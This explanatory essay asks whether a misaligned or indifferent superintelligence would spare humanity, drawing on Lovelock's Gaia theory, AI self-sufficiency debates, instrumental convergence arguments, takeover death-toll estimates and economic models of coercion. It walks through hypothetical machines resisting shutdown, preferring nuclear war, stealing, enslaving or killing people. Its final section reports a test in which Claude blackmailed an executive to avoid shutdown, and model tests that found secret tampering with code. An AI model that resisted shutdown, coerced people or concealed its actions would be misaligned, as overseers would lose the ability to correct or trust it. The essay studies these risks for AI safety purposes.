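Here f is the factor by which plants speed up weathering, 13.7 and 0.25 are values common in earlier studies, and the 3 comes from assuming that each doubling of carbon dioxide warms the Earth by 3°C. The warming is about 5°C if f is 2, and about 18°C if f is 10. This ignores life's effects on clouds and on the brightness of the land. Rotting plants and soils would release a limited stock of carbon fairly soon, but the thermostat takes around half a million years to adjust. Lovelock was therefore right that life cools the planet, but much of the benefit would matter only to a machine that planned hundreds of thousands of years ahead.

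### Whether the Sun gives machines a reason to keep plants

The Sun's brightening is slower still. Haqq-Misra and Wolf expect it to reach about 20 per cent in 2 billion years, or 1 per cent every 100 million years. They calculate that plants could last another 1.35 to 1.87 billion years before running out of carbon dioxide or overheating. In 1982, Lovelock and Michael Whitfield estimated only 100 million years. *Seafloor Weathering and Stochastic Outgassing Unlikely to Significantly Shorten the Future Lifespan* (2025) finds that a lifespan of at least a billion years is still likely, although large swings in volcanic gases could shorten it.

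By contrast, Appleyard, who edited *Novacene*, reports that Lovelock expected the age of cyborgs to last about a century. The Sun brightens by about one part in a hundred million in that time. Even machines that cared about the distant future could put off dealing with the brightening for millions of years.

Lovelock had a more urgent reason for keeping the planet cool. In *Gaia's Fever*, he compares the Earth to an old person who might not survive an accident that a young one would. If an asteroid or a huge volcanic eruption hit an already warm planet, so much life might die that the Earth could no longer control its temperature. He thought an average of 47°C, compared with about 15°C now, would start an irreversible slide towards conditions like those on Venus, which even "silicon-based intelligence" could not survive. Haqq-Misra and Wolf estimate that the Earth would lose much of its water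 to space at nearer 77°C, so Lovelock's limit may be too low. But machines that stayed on Earth would have reason to avoid either temperature.

Machines would not necessarily need plants to keep the Earth cool. In the BBC Science Focus interview *James Lovelock*, Lovelock suggested that the cyborgs might put up mirrors to reflect sunlight, and thought they could easily manage such projects. A sunshade that blocked 1 per cent of the Sun's light would cancel 100 million years of brightening. Haqq-Misra and Wolf also discuss sunshades, along with reflective particles in the upper atmosphere and moving the Earth to a wider orbit, as ways to prolong life, but a machine could use the same methods on a lifeless planet. At first, leaving forests and plankton alone would probably take less effort, since they already help cool the Earth.

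Lovelock's wording allows for this change. He writes that the cyborgs will need people and the organic world "initially at least", and that their age will mark the end of nearly 4 billion years of biological life on Earth.

The argument is also weaker for people than for plants. Lovelock told BBC Science Focus that the plant kingdom has to stay because something must turn sunlight into energy and food, whereas humans contribute "more on the intelligence level". He expected cyborgs to surpass humans there by thinking about 10,000 times faster. People also heat the planet by burning fossil fuels, so a machine whose only goal was to keep the Earth cool might protect the algae whose shells form chalk and see humans as part of the problem. Lovelock hoped that cyborgs would enjoy having people around, as Londoners enjoy the plants at Kew Gardens, but that would be a preference rather than a need.

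### What computers need

Today's machines need much more from the Earth than a tolerable climate. Aczel, Chamanara and colleagues (2026), in *Environmental Cost of AI's Energy Use*, describe AI as a material system that depends on electricity, water, land, advanced chips and minerals. According to the International Energy Agency's overview *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025 and will use about 950 in 2030, around 3 per cent of the world's supply. Nearly all of this energy turns into heat. In an advanced AI data centre, a server rack the size of a large refrigerator gives off as much heat as 30 gas boilers.

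Many data centres cool their equipment by evaporating water. *Tech Thirst* (Le and Selvaraju) estimates that data centres consumed 222 billion litres for cooling in 2025, and that this could reach 644 billion by 2030, or 388 billion with aggressive water saving. Travel Tomorrow reports a United Nations University estimate that generating data centres' electricity took about 4.5 trillion litres in 2025, some 20 times as much as cooling. Such estimates vary widely with the source of the electricity and with what counts as water use.

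How much water machines would need depends heavily on their design and location. In 2025, Amazon's data centres used 0.02 litres per kilowatt-hour in Stockholm and 2.85 in Jakarta. Le and Selvaraju calculate that, for each kilowatt-hour of computing, dry cooling, which uses air, saves about 2.15 litres of water but takes another 0.30 to 0.74 kilowatt-hours of electricity. A machine with plenty of power but little water could use dry cooling.

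Computers don't need air that people can breathe, and it may harm them. In 2018 Microsoft sealed 864 servers in a steel tube filled with dry nitrogen and sank it 36 metres deep off the Orkney Islands. Over two years the servers failed at one-eighth of the rate on land. The engineers suspected that this was mainly because nitrogen corrodes parts less than oxygen does, and because nobody was there to bump into them. Humidity and salt also cause corrosion, and the tube kept the salt out. The cold seawater around it cooled the servers without using any fresh water.

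This would not give a machine much reason to remove oxygen from the whole atmosphere, since a sealed box would take far fewer resources. It does mean the machine's hardware gives it little reason to keep the air breathable. A machine that gets its electricity from burning gas is an exception, because burning gas requires oxygen. Oxygen also helps the Earth keep its water over geological time, because it captures hydrogen that would otherwise escape into space.

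The writer Zoltan Istvan claims in Merion West that a machine as intelligent as a person would prefer a stable planet with many species to an ecological wasteland, and might protect it from humans. A computer's need for power and cooling supports the preference for stability, but not for many species. Legal Planet offers a better reason for a machine to value species. The DNA in a coral reef and the interactions among its inhabitants contain a vast amount of information, and information becomes more valuable to those better at analysing it. Even a machine with no present use for the reef might keep it in case it proved useful later.

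The needs lead to quite different kinds of protection:

| Need | What a machine would have reason to protect | What could remove the reason |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Power stations, grids, and rivers that supply dams or cool generators | Power sources that use little water |
| Cooling | Cool air or water near its buildings | A move to a colder place or the sea bed |
| Fresh water | The rivers and aquifers it draws on | Dry cooling or seawater |
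| Minerals | Access to mines, though not the land above the ore | Recycling or substitutes |
| Spare parts and new chips | Factories, transport and skilled workers | Robots that can do the work |
| Information | Species and ecosystems it has not yet studied | Complete records of them |

The need for minerals can even work against conservation, since a machine short of copper would have reason to dig up a forest to reach a deposit beneath it.

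### The people behind the chips

A data centre cannot keep itself running for long. Microsoft planned to replace all the servers in an undersea centre about every five years, and making new ones requires one of the most complicated supply chains in the world. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, writes in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence that the work includes mining very pure quartz, turning it into silicon wafers, etching the wafers into chips, constructing buildings for the chips and keeping the power on. Cotra calls a population of AI systems "self-sufficient" if it could go on making copies of itself after every human had died. An AI that killed everyone before that was possible would also destroy itself.

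Some of the necessary knowledge exists only in workers' heads. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 debate between Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee, Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears but leaves the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks it could take the rest of humanity decades to restart the factories, because thousands of specialists in Taiwan know things like which settings stop a particular machine from going wrong. Cotra replies that companies have a strong incentive to train AI on this knowledge, and that a sufficiently capable AI could work out the rest by trial and error.

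They also disagree about robots. Cotra thinks the main obstacle is that robots' minds cannot yet make proper use of their bodies. Lee thinks the bodies are a serious problem too. No robot hand matches a human one, and a robot that has to return to the factory every week with a worn elbow is not much use in a remote mine. He expects robots to take over 95 to 99 per cent of many jobs, leaving people to do the rest, which would be spread over too many places for a few thousand workers to cover.

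Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people are needed to sustain today's AI systems. She thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years. Lee's median estimate is 50 years, with less than a 10 per cent chance in the next 20 and a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it never happens. Yamakawa (2024) suggests in *The Path to Self-Sustaining AI* that reaching self-sufficiency without human help could take more than a century. That estimate is weak evidence because it comes from asking language models to rate the difficulty of 21 technologies, from self-repair to obtaining raw materials.

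Until machines reach that point, their dependence gives people some bargaining power. But it protects only the people whose work the machines need, not humanity as a whole. Even 80 million people would be only about 1 per cent of the world's population, although they would also need others to feed and look after them. These workers would not have to be free, either. Lee thinks that a decade or more before full self-sufficiency, an AI could in principle run a society in which people wore cameras and earpieces and did as they were told, though he hopes they would refuse. Cotra worries that once only a few thousand people are needed, an AI could coerce enough workers or recruit willing ones.

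### Why a machine might prevent a nuclear war

A large nuclear war would be a disaster for people and for any machine that depended on them. Warheads could destroy power stations and chip factories. Survivors would be busy looking for food, and trade in spare parts would stop. Data centres might also be targeted, as the IEA notes they already have been in recent conflicts.

A machine whose only final goal is to prove theorems would have a reason to prevent nuclear war. It might expect to prove 10,000 theorems a year for the next 100 years, a million in all. If a nuclear war broke out today, the machine might at best run on surviving local power for five years, until its servers wore out, proving 50,000 theorems and losing the other 950,000. If the chance of such a war is 1 per cent, preventing it is worth 1 per cent of 950,000, or 9,500 theorems. The machine should therefore be willing to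 spend almost a year's work on prevention, perhaps by helping governments to recognise false alarms.

If robots had taken over the repairs and could rebuild the power supply and the factories in ten years, a war would mean only 100,000 fewer theorems. Removing a 1 per cent chance of war would then save 1,000 theorems on average, or about five weeks' work. If the robots could work from shelters and lose only a year, removing the same risk would save less than four days' work.

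A machine with no concern for people might even prefer the war. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that people will soon switch it off if peace continues, and no chance that they will after a war. It would then prove 800,000 theorems on average if peace continued, and 900,000 if there were a war followed by ten years of rebuilding.

These numbers are invented, but they show that the reason is strongest when the machine has a long-term goal and cannot manage without people. A machine that will finish its task by Friday has almost no such reason to prevent a war next year. The reason also does not limit the machine's methods. The theorem-prover might decide that the most reliable way to prevent a nuclear war was to take control of the weapons, or of the governments that own them.

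A pandemic kills people without damaging equipment. A machine that needed human workers would have good reason to stop one, but it would lose that reason once it no longer needed them. It might still want to prevent a nuclear war to protect its factories.

### Life as a backup

Even a self-sufficient machine could suffer damage that its robots could not repair. Planned Obsolescence mentions that such machines might have to guard against geomagnetic storms, disturbances caused by eruptions on the Sun. A severe storm can damage power grids but does little direct harm to living things. *Advanced AI, Space, Life, Logics, Ethics*, a post on an AI developers' forum, argues that a superintelligence would therefore keep biological life as an "essential backup system", able to adapt to the unexpected and to produce intelligence again.

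Most living things would be a very slow backup for rebuilding technology. Lovelock pointed out that evolution took 3.7 billion years to get from the first primitive life to a creature capable of understanding the world. If evolution started again from microbes and took as long, the Earth would become too hot for plants well before it finished. Starting from apes or crows might take less time, but nobody knows whether it would work at all. Humans are the only species known to be able to rebuild technology, because they have built it before.

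A machine might therefore keep some people for this purpose. *Message to Any Future AI* proposes publishing arguments like this on the internet, in the hope that a future AI with no concern for humans will read them and decide that sparing people is in its own interest. *An Appeal to AI Superintelligence*, on the forum LessWrong, makes the related "option value" argument that people might turn out to be useful later and extinction cannot be undone. A commenter there objects that such arguments give an AI no reason to make the people's lives worth living. A rejoinder with the same title as the post accepts that there may be reasons to keep some humans, but far fewer than are alive today.

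The machine would have other ways to protect itself against disaster. It could store copies of its software in deep vaults, with spare chips and robots shielded from solar storms, and put more of them on the Moon. Those copies would restart with the machine's own goals, whereas people might rebuild it with different goals or decide not to rebuild it.

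## What a machine would gain or lose by sparing humanity

Suppose that machines can mine, build and repair everything they use, and that they care nothing for people. According to a long-running argument in AI safety, a powerful machine's indifference would be fatal to humanity, because people depend on land, air and sunlight that the machine could put to other uses.

### The same means to many ends

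Omohundro (2008) began the argument with a chess-playing robot. Nobody would build one to do harm, but it wins no games while switched off, and it could win more with extra computers. According to Self-Aware Systems' *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), a version of the same argument, unless people designed the robot very carefully, it would try to stop them from unplugging it, break into other machines to copy itself, and try to steal resources.

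Bostrom generalised this into the instrumental convergence thesis, that agents with very different final goals will tend to seek the same means. He lists survival, keeping one's final goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. Resources matter most here. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) notes that most resources are in space, so machines would want to go there. But if others already hold resources, a machine would also have reason to get them by trade, manipulation, theft, domination or murder.

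A machine with a limited goal may still keep using resources. In one of Bostrom's examples, a machine wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can use more resources to check the count repeatedly. Each check is worth less than the one before, but the machine will continue if using the resources has no downside and it has nothing better to do. Bostrom allows that gathering resources may not be worth the trouble for an agent that has no easy way to do it, and that rivals may have taken everything within reach.

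Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) give a mathematical version in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*. They divide the universe into regions, score the state of each region for the agent, and add up the scores. The agent is indifferent to a region if nothing that happens there changes its score. Suppose a project in such a region would replace all the resources it used and produce a surplus, as a solar panel eventually generates more energy than was used to make it. The surplus can't lower the agent's total score, because the agent could leave it unused. If the surplus makes a higher score possible in another region, the agent's best plan includes taking it.

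If an agent is indifferent to a region where people live, it will trade with them only while trade brings in more than force would. The agent's indifference to the region is the important assumption. Benson-Tilsen and Soares say that readers who already find Omohundro's argument obvious will find their theorems trivial.

### How strong the convergence is

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow drops that assumption in *Instrumental Divergence*. He imagines a superintelligence called Sia whose desires are chosen at random from all possible desires, so Sia may care about any detail of the world. When Sia has two options with different consequences, such as demolishing a city for its steel or leaving the city alone, it is exactly as likely to prefer one as the other.

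Gallow also distinguishes what would be useful to have from what is worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help most people reach their goals, but few try to get it, because they value their time more. A machine whose only goal was to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would have no reason to stop on the way to develop advanced technology.

Gallow does find three general tendencies. Two of them are that Sia leans towards acts with more predictable results and, at least in many simple cases, towards keeping its present desires. Suppose Sia can either keep its desires and then choose between *a* and *b*, or change them in a way that makes it choose *a*. Two of the three possible outcomes involve keeping its desires. If Sia's desires are random and each outcome is equally likely to be its favourite, it will keep its desires in two cases out of three.

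The remaining tendency is to keep options open. If Sia can take a prize today or wait and choose among four others, it will wait four times out of five, because today's prize is its favourite only one time in five. This is different from wanting to survive. In Gallow's example, Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. Sia is more likely to play roulette because it leads to more choices, despite a one-in-six chance of dying each time.

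None of these tendencies gives much reason to think Sia would kill people. People might threaten Sia's goals, but they might also help with them, and a world without other agents might offer Sia fewer choices. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Southan, Ward and Semler, rejects even more of the thesis by denying that rational agents must preserve their goals. It argues that an agent that gives up a goal no longer has it, so the agent isn't failing to take the means to a goal it has.

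Gallow's result is compatible with the theorem of Benson-Tilsen and Soares because the two concern different agents. Gallow's agent has random desires about every detail of the world, including human cities, and half the time these favour leaving the cities standing. The theorem covers agents such as a machine that wants only paperclips, which has no desires about cities. Developers neither pick an AI's desires at random nor train it to want only paperclips, so neither result settles what real systems would do. Gallow concludes that people need to study what desires, if any, AI systems are likely to have.

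Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that writers on AI risk often run together:

1. Power would help agents to reach a wide range of goals.
2. A wide range of agents will therefore pursue power.
3. They will pursue it so far that, if they succeed, humanity permanently loses control of its future.

The argument that AI threatens humanity's existence needs the third claim, but Thorstad thinks the argument's defenders have mostly supported the first. Thorstad could use more money, but would not rob a bank even if guaranteed to get away with it, because other people's welfare and the rule of law matter too. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about countries, which can seek power without wanting to obliterate every competitor.

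Some researchers have tried to prove that machines will seek power. In the best-known attempt, from 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues consider all the ways of assigning values to the states a machine could be in. A machine that has shut down stays in a single state, while a running machine can reach many. If we shuffle the values among the states, the highest will usually land on a state the machine can reach only by staying on. In this sense, most sets of values give a machine reason to avoid shutdown.

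Thorstad responds by swapping the "off" state for "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the machine does things like counting sheep. The machine can move around inside Dreamland but never leave. Dreamland contains more states than the rest of the machine's world, so the same theorem implies that most sets of values favour going there. If machines would go, providing a Dreamland would be an easy way to remove the danger. If they wouldn't, because counting sheep forever is much like being off, then the number of states is a poor guide to what machines will do. Thorstad adds that shuffling the values of someone who helps old ladies across the road would produce many robbers and murderers, but this doesn't show that the person nearly became one.

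Thorstad also doubts that training will go wrong on a large enough scale. Known failures are mostly small and involve simple systems. One agent, whose reward depended on how few dry tomatoes it could see, put a bucket over its head. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a much worse failure, in which a superintelligence, told to cure cancer, quickly gives everyone tumours so that it can test treatments. Thorstad put this plan to the language model GPT-4o, which rejected it and gave sensible moral reasons.

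This test is the weakest part of Thorstad's case. It shows that the model understands what people want, but Häggström's Go machine understood the Ten Commandments without caring about them. Answering a question in a chat is also very different from acting with great power.

These criticisms don't refute the narrower thesis that a machine has reason to take resources if having more would always advance its goal and it cares about nothing that conflicts with taking them. Convergence alone doesn't show that developers are likely to build such a machine.

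### How indifference could kill

Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?* considers a machine that is completely indifferent to people and all other sentient life. One reason it might kill them is that living things contain energy. Soares recalls, without having rechecked the calculation, that burning a square metre of the biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as a square metre of sunlight provides in a day. The Sun provides far more energy overall, but the machine can use both sources, so burning the forests is worthwhile whenever they yield more energy than it takes to collect them.

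The machine might also kill people indirectly. If it surrounded the Sun with solar collectors (a Dyson sphere), the Earth would freeze. A commenter called Paul thinks the damage would more probably come from industry on Earth, which could grow so fast that it ruined the climate. The If Anyone Builds It piece *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?* suggests that a machine might boil away the oceans to cool its computers.

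Soares' other reason is that people who have built one superintelligence could build another, which might have different goals and enough power to interfere with the first. Soares thinks killing everyone would be easier than watching them all closely enough to prevent this. But another commenter thinks watching them would take only a tiny share of the energy available to a machine with a whole solar system at its disposal. The machine could assign several superintelligent guards to each person, and running them would not take much more energy than the person's own body uses.

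### The price of sparing the Earth

We can work out how much sunlight a machine would lose by leaving the Earth's share alone. By the time the Sun's light reaches the Earth, it has spread over a sphere with an area of 4π*d*², where *d* is the distance from the Sun, about 150 million kilometres. The Earth blocks a disc with an area of π*R*², where *R* is its radius, about 6,400 kilometres. The Earth's share is therefore:

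π*R*² / 4π*d*² = (*R* / 2*d*)² = (6,400 / 300,000,000)² ≈ 4.5 × 10<sup>−10</sup>

The Earth receives about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's output. Keeping people alive could take much less. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so 8 billion people need 800 gigawatts, or around one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Growing their food would take a good deal more.

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky disputes the argument that a superintelligence would leave the Earth alone because the Solar System is so large. The Earth receives about 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's light, and the same fraction of the businessman Bernard Arnault's fortune of about $170 billion is $77. Arnault could easily afford to give a stranger $77, but he would need some reason to do it, and a machine would likewise need a reason to spare the Earth. The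 *If Anyone Builds It* supplement makes the same point with the example of keeping 41 stones in your house, which hardly anyone does even though it would take almost no effort.

Sparing the Earth would also take some engineering. Collectors closer to the Sun orbit faster than the Earth does. A ring of them halfway between the Sun and the Earth would go round in about 129 days, so any gap left to let sunlight through would soon drift out of line with the Earth. The collectors would also give off heat, which could overheat the planet unless the machine aimed it elsewhere. *If Anyone Builds It* accepts that a superintelligence could probably solve these problems, but it would have to make the effort.

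Machines would mainly lose time by sparing people, according to *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* by Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. Greenblatt guesses that keeping people alive would delay the machines' industrial growth by less than a month, and very probably by less than a year. A delay matters because the expansion of the universe is carrying distant galaxies permanently out of reach. But the machines could keep spreading for billions of years, and a month is only one 12-billionth of a billion years. Greenblatt puts the loss at well under a billionth of everything they could eventually obtain.

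Sparing humanity would take so few of the machines' resources that even slight kindness, of the sort that Christiano and Soares debated, could be reason enough to do it. However, Greenblatt expects that preserving the Earth's environment would take more resources than keeping people alive in shelters, and that storing them as computer simulations of their brains would take even less, perhaps a trillionth of the machines' resources. A machine with only a weak wish to keep people alive might therefore choose shelters or simulations and still boil the oceans.

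In some situations, a machine would lose more by sparing humanity. A very impatient machine might mind a month's delay a great deal, though Greenblatt notes that it would also be less interested in a takeover that took years to bring benefits. The commenter Paul expects that if several machines were racing each other, being a few days faster could win one of them a much larger share of the total, even though the delay would reduce that total by almost nothing. Soares doubts that there would be a long struggle, because one machine would probably gain a decisive lead. A machine might also neglect to spare humanity, as people and organisations often neglect things they care about very slightly.

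### One estimate of the death toll

Greenblatt estimates that if misaligned AI systems took over, the chance of human extinction would be about 25 per cent, and about 50 per cent of people would die on average. "Death" here includes altering a person's mind so much, without their consent, that they effectively become someone else. These are personal judgements from what Greenblatt calls low-effort notes on a very speculative topic.

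Greenblatt first estimates the risk from industrial growth. He thinks there is an 85 per cent chance that the machines would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, and an 80 per cent chance that a small motive would be enough. Multiplying these gives about a 70 per cent chance that people are spared for this reason. Greenblatt raises this to about 75 per cent, because the machines might have a stronger motive or might not want to grow so fast. That leaves a 25 per cent chance that industry kills a large share of humanity, which includes a 15 per cent chance that it kills everyone.

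Greenblatt then adds two other causes:

| Cause | Deaths short of extinction | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial growth | 25% chance that a large share of people die, counting extinction | 15% |
| A wish to kill or drastically alter people | 8% chance of many deaths | 4% |
| The takeover itself | 25% of people on average, if industry has not killed everyone | 5%, on the same condition |

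The chances of extinction add up to about 25 per cent. In the other 75 per cent of cases, Greenblatt expects about 35 per cent of people to die, which adds roughly another 25 percentage points to the expected share of people killed. Slight kindness does little to prevent deaths in the takeover itself. Killing many people might make the takeover much more likely to succeed, so a machine would need a strong motive to spare them. Weaker machines might kill more people than stronger ones, because they would find it harder to win or keep power without killing.

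A reader who accepted the outline of this argument gave very different numbers, putting the chance that the machines would have even a small motive at no more than 10 to 15 per cent. Only about 1 per cent came from the machines' own preferences. The reader argued that if developers had managed to make an AI care about people, they would probably have prevented the takeover too. If they had only partly succeeded, the AI would be more likely to fill the world with crude simulated humans who praised its work all day.

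Replacing Greenblatt's 85 per cent with 12 per cent, and leaving the other steps unchanged, raises the estimated chance that industry kills most people from 25 per cent to about 90 per cent. The estimate therefore depends mainly on what a misaligned machine would care about, which neither of them can measure.

Most of the reader's 10 to 15 per cent came from the possibility that aliens might pay the machine to keep humans alive, now or in future. Greenblatt also counts this possibility, along with deals between parties that never meet, in which each predicts what the other would do in return. Soares finds it plausible that a machine would store people's brain states and sell them to aliens, but says that deals between parties that never meet have always looked like "mumbojumbo". The reader points out that the aliens would have to mind the loss of these particular humans so much that a trillion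 happy beings elsewhere could not make up for it.

### Trading with a superintelligence

In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), the economist Henry Thompson argues that a machine with no concern for human welfare could still do better by leaving people alive and productive. Thompson imagines a machine whose goal is to make paperclips and which needs zinc that people own. It can either buy the zinc or steal it.

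In the simplest version, governments are still strong enough to punish the machine. The best outcome for the machine is to steal the zinc without any response, the second best is to buy it, and the worst is to steal it and be punished. People will punish a theft only if they lose less by punishing it than by putting up with it. If so, the machine expects punishment and buys the zinc.

Thompson then makes the machine too strong for any government to punish, but gives it equally strong rivals. If it steals everything, people move some of their production to a rival's territory, where they lose less. The machine can avoid this by "skimming", taking little enough that people prefer to stay. Let *S* be what it gets by stealing everything once, *T* what it gets each year by skimming, and *s* what it gets each year after people have moved. Thompson assumes that *S* > *T* > *s*, and that honest trade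 would bring in less than *s*. The machine's patience, δ, is the value it places today on a unit of zinc that arrives in a year. If δ is 0.9, it values next year's zinc at 90 per cent of this year's.

Skimming forever is worth *T* / (1 − δ), and stealing is worth *S* + δ*s* / (1 − δ). The machine therefore skims if:

δ ≥ (*S* − *T*) / (*S* − *s*)

Suppose a machine could steal 100 tonnes now and 10 tonnes in each later year, or skim 40 tonnes every year. Skimming is worth more if the discount factor δ is above 60 / 90, or about 0.67. With a δ of 0.9, skimming is worth 400 tonnes and stealing is worth 190.

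In the second extension, people have nowhere to go because one machine rules everywhere. The same formula applies, but the machine taxes people instead of skimming. If it takes everything, people have no reason to produce much the next year, so a patient machine will rule like a dictator who wants a rich country to tax. It might bind itself to a fixed tax rate to encourage production. Thompson extends this to slavery, and expects a patient owner to provide food, healthcare and education if these increased output. Thompson expects a machine to be patient because it has no natural lifespan, and warns that designing AI systems to care only about the short term could make them more destructive.

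The last extension also removes the machine's interest in the future, by giving it a single chance to take what it can. People respond by producing only enough for themselves. The machine can't steal zinc that nobody has produced, so it can get a large amount only by paying in advance. If getting the zinc immediately would be worth 50 to the machine, and ignoring people is worth 30, it will pay as long as it values later delivery at 60 per cent or more of immediate delivery. Thompson took this idea from a study of traders and bandits in nineteenth-century Africa. The argument works only if the machine cannot force people to produce, because a machine that could enslave them, as in Thompson's second extension, would not need to pay them.

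Thompson concludes that the worst outcome can happen only if people cannot punish the machine, people cannot escape it, and the machine is too impatient to wait for what they will produce.

### Whether people would stay worth keeping

All three extensions assume that the machine still wants what people produce. Thompson defends this assumption with the theory of comparative advantage. Even if the machine is better than people at everything, it may gain more by designing starships and leaving people to produce the zinc.

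Yudkowsky illustrates the same theory with two countries. Freedonia needs 6 hours to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns. Sylvania needs 10 hours for either. Without trade, making 30 of each takes Freedonia 26 hours and Sylvania 50. If Freedonia makes extra buns and trades 30 of them for 15 extra hot dogs from Sylvania, each country still ends up with 30 of each, but Freedonia works 25 hours and Sylvania 45. Both save time, even though Freedonia makes both goods faster.

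But this calculation assumes that Sylvania's workers will go on existing. It doesn't compare what they produce with what Freedonia could produce on their land. When cars and tractors arrived, horses could still pull carts, but their work was often worth less than the hay they ate, and many went to the slaughterhouse. Similarly, people might be able to do useful work for a superintelligence and still be a poor use of the food, land and sunlight they need.

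Soares expects a capable enough machine to take people apart once it can turn their atoms into better trading partners, or into robots that work without pay. Thompson's model has no such option, but one is easy to add. Suppose the machine can spend the equivalent of 200 tonnes of zinc to remove everyone and put robots on their land, which produce 100 tonnes a year for it, starting at once. Taxing people brings in 40 tonnes a year, as before. With a δ of 0.9, taxing is worth 400 tonnes in total and replacing people is worth 1,000 − 200, or 800. With a δ of 0.5, taxing is worth 80 tonnes and replacing people is worth nothing.

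These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a machine's patience can harm people as well as protect them. In Thompson's model, a patient machine spares people because it wants their future output. But once robots can use the same land better than people can, a patient machine is the most willing to accept the losses involved in replacing them. Thompson's argument is therefore strongest for the period when machines are powerful enough to take over but still need human workers. Cotra expects this period to be much shorter than Lee does.

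Thompson briefly considers a machine that needs nothing from people and harms them only as a side effect, for example through pollution. People could then pay it to stop, and the worse the harm, the more they would be willing to pay. But they would still need to offer something that the machine wanted and could not get more easily by taking it or making it itself. Yudkowsky compares this to trying to sell Arnault a single Oreo cookie for $77. Even if Arnault wants a cookie, he can buy one for much less elsewhere.

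Bostrom warned in 2012 against relying on instrumental reasons to keep a superintelligence safe. A machine whose goal is to calculate the digits of pi might cooperate with people for years, then destroy humanity as soon as doing so would let it calculate more digits.

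## What experiments show about the values of current AI models

How a powerful machine would treat people depends largely on what it would care about. Researchers can't test a superintelligence, but they can test today's language models, which learn from human writing to produce text and can carry out tasks on computers. Researchers have made models choose between hundreds of possible outcomes, asked them whom to rescue from sinking boats, and put them in charge of invented countries with nuclear weapons. As with the data-centre manager, words like "value" and "prefer" here describe only how a model chooses.

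### How a value gets into a model

A language model is first trained to predict the next word in human writing. If most people who write about whaling treat it as cruel, a model that predicts their sentences well will tend to express the same judgement, even though nobody gave it a rule about whales.

AI models' attitudes can be as inconsistent as people's. In *Speciesism in AI* (2025), Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues asked four models to continue phrases about killing, processing or eating animals. The models objected about 95 per cent of the time when the animal was a cat, dog or dolphin, but went along with the phrase about 59 per cent of the time when it was a pig, cow or chicken. This difference roughly matches how Western societies treat these animals.

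Developers then ask raters to compare the model's answers, and train the model to give more of the kinds of answer the raters prefer. This can make the model considerate, but it can also teach it merely to sound considerate, because the raters usually judge only what it writes.

Developers also write down principles for their models, such as Anthropic's "constitution" for Claude and OpenAI's "Model Spec". Training on principles can change what a model does as well as what it says. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) describes a test in which Claude works for a simulated company and discovers that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. In May 2026 Anthropic reported that training on safety principles and on stories about well-behaved AI had cut Claude's rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent. More recent Claude models score at or near zero. But Anthropic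 also found other misconduct in tests of models working alone, such as secretly tampering with code, so the fall in blackmail does not necessarily mean that the models have acquired a general concern for people.

Researchers can try to add a particular value in a similar way. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained models on documents meant to instil compassion. They tested the models with 26 questions about situations not in the documents, some involving invented species. A model that had only memorised phrases about cows would have trouble with an animal nobody had written about.

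### Turning choices into a scale

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) used a large number of forced choices to try to infer what models value. They wrote 500 outcomes, including receiving a kayak, a 10 per cent fall in global poverty and a devastating asteroid impact. They showed these in pairs to 23 models, which had to answer "A" or "B".

A statistical model then gave each outcome a position on a scale, called its utility. It assumes that a model's valuation of an outcome varies from one answer to the next around an average μ, with a variance σ². The chance that the model prefers outcome *x* to outcome *y* is then:

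P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μ<sub>x</sub> − μ<sub>y</sub>) / √(σ<sub>x</sub>² + σ<sub>y</sub>²))

Φ uses the bell curve to turn a distance into a probability. If *x* and *y* have the same average, the chance is 50 per cent. If *x* is one unit higher and each variance is 0.5, the chance is Φ(1), or about 84 per cent. A computer searches for the averages and variances that best reproduce all the answers. Only the differences between utilities matter, so adding 10 to every average would leave the predictions unchanged.

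A utility scale can describe a model's choices only if they are reasonably consistent. A model that prefers a kayak to a horse, a horse to a parrot, and a parrot to a kayak has no single ranking. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of the sampled sets of three options formed such a loop. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire, the largest models also named the option with the highest utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

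Some of the values were disturbing. Mazeika and colleagues calculated that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. To get these rates, they fitted a curve to the utility of *N* lives from each country:

U(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b*

If two countries have the same *a*, the number of American lives worth one Japanese life is e raised to the power (*b*<sub>Japan</sub> − *b*<sub>US</sub>) / *a*. A gap of 2.3*a* between the curves gives a rate of ten to one, and half that gap gives about three to one, so a moderate error in the curves can change the rate a great deal. The curves also imply that going from 10 lives to 100 adds only as much utility as going from 1 to 10, which would be a strange way to value lives.

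The results on power were mixed. Larger models tended to give lower utility to outcomes in which an AI gained power by coercion, although the instrumental convergence thesis holds that power is useful for almost any goal. Larger models were also more opposed to future changes in their own preferences, but Mazeika and colleagues point out that this doesn't show that models actively resist such changes.

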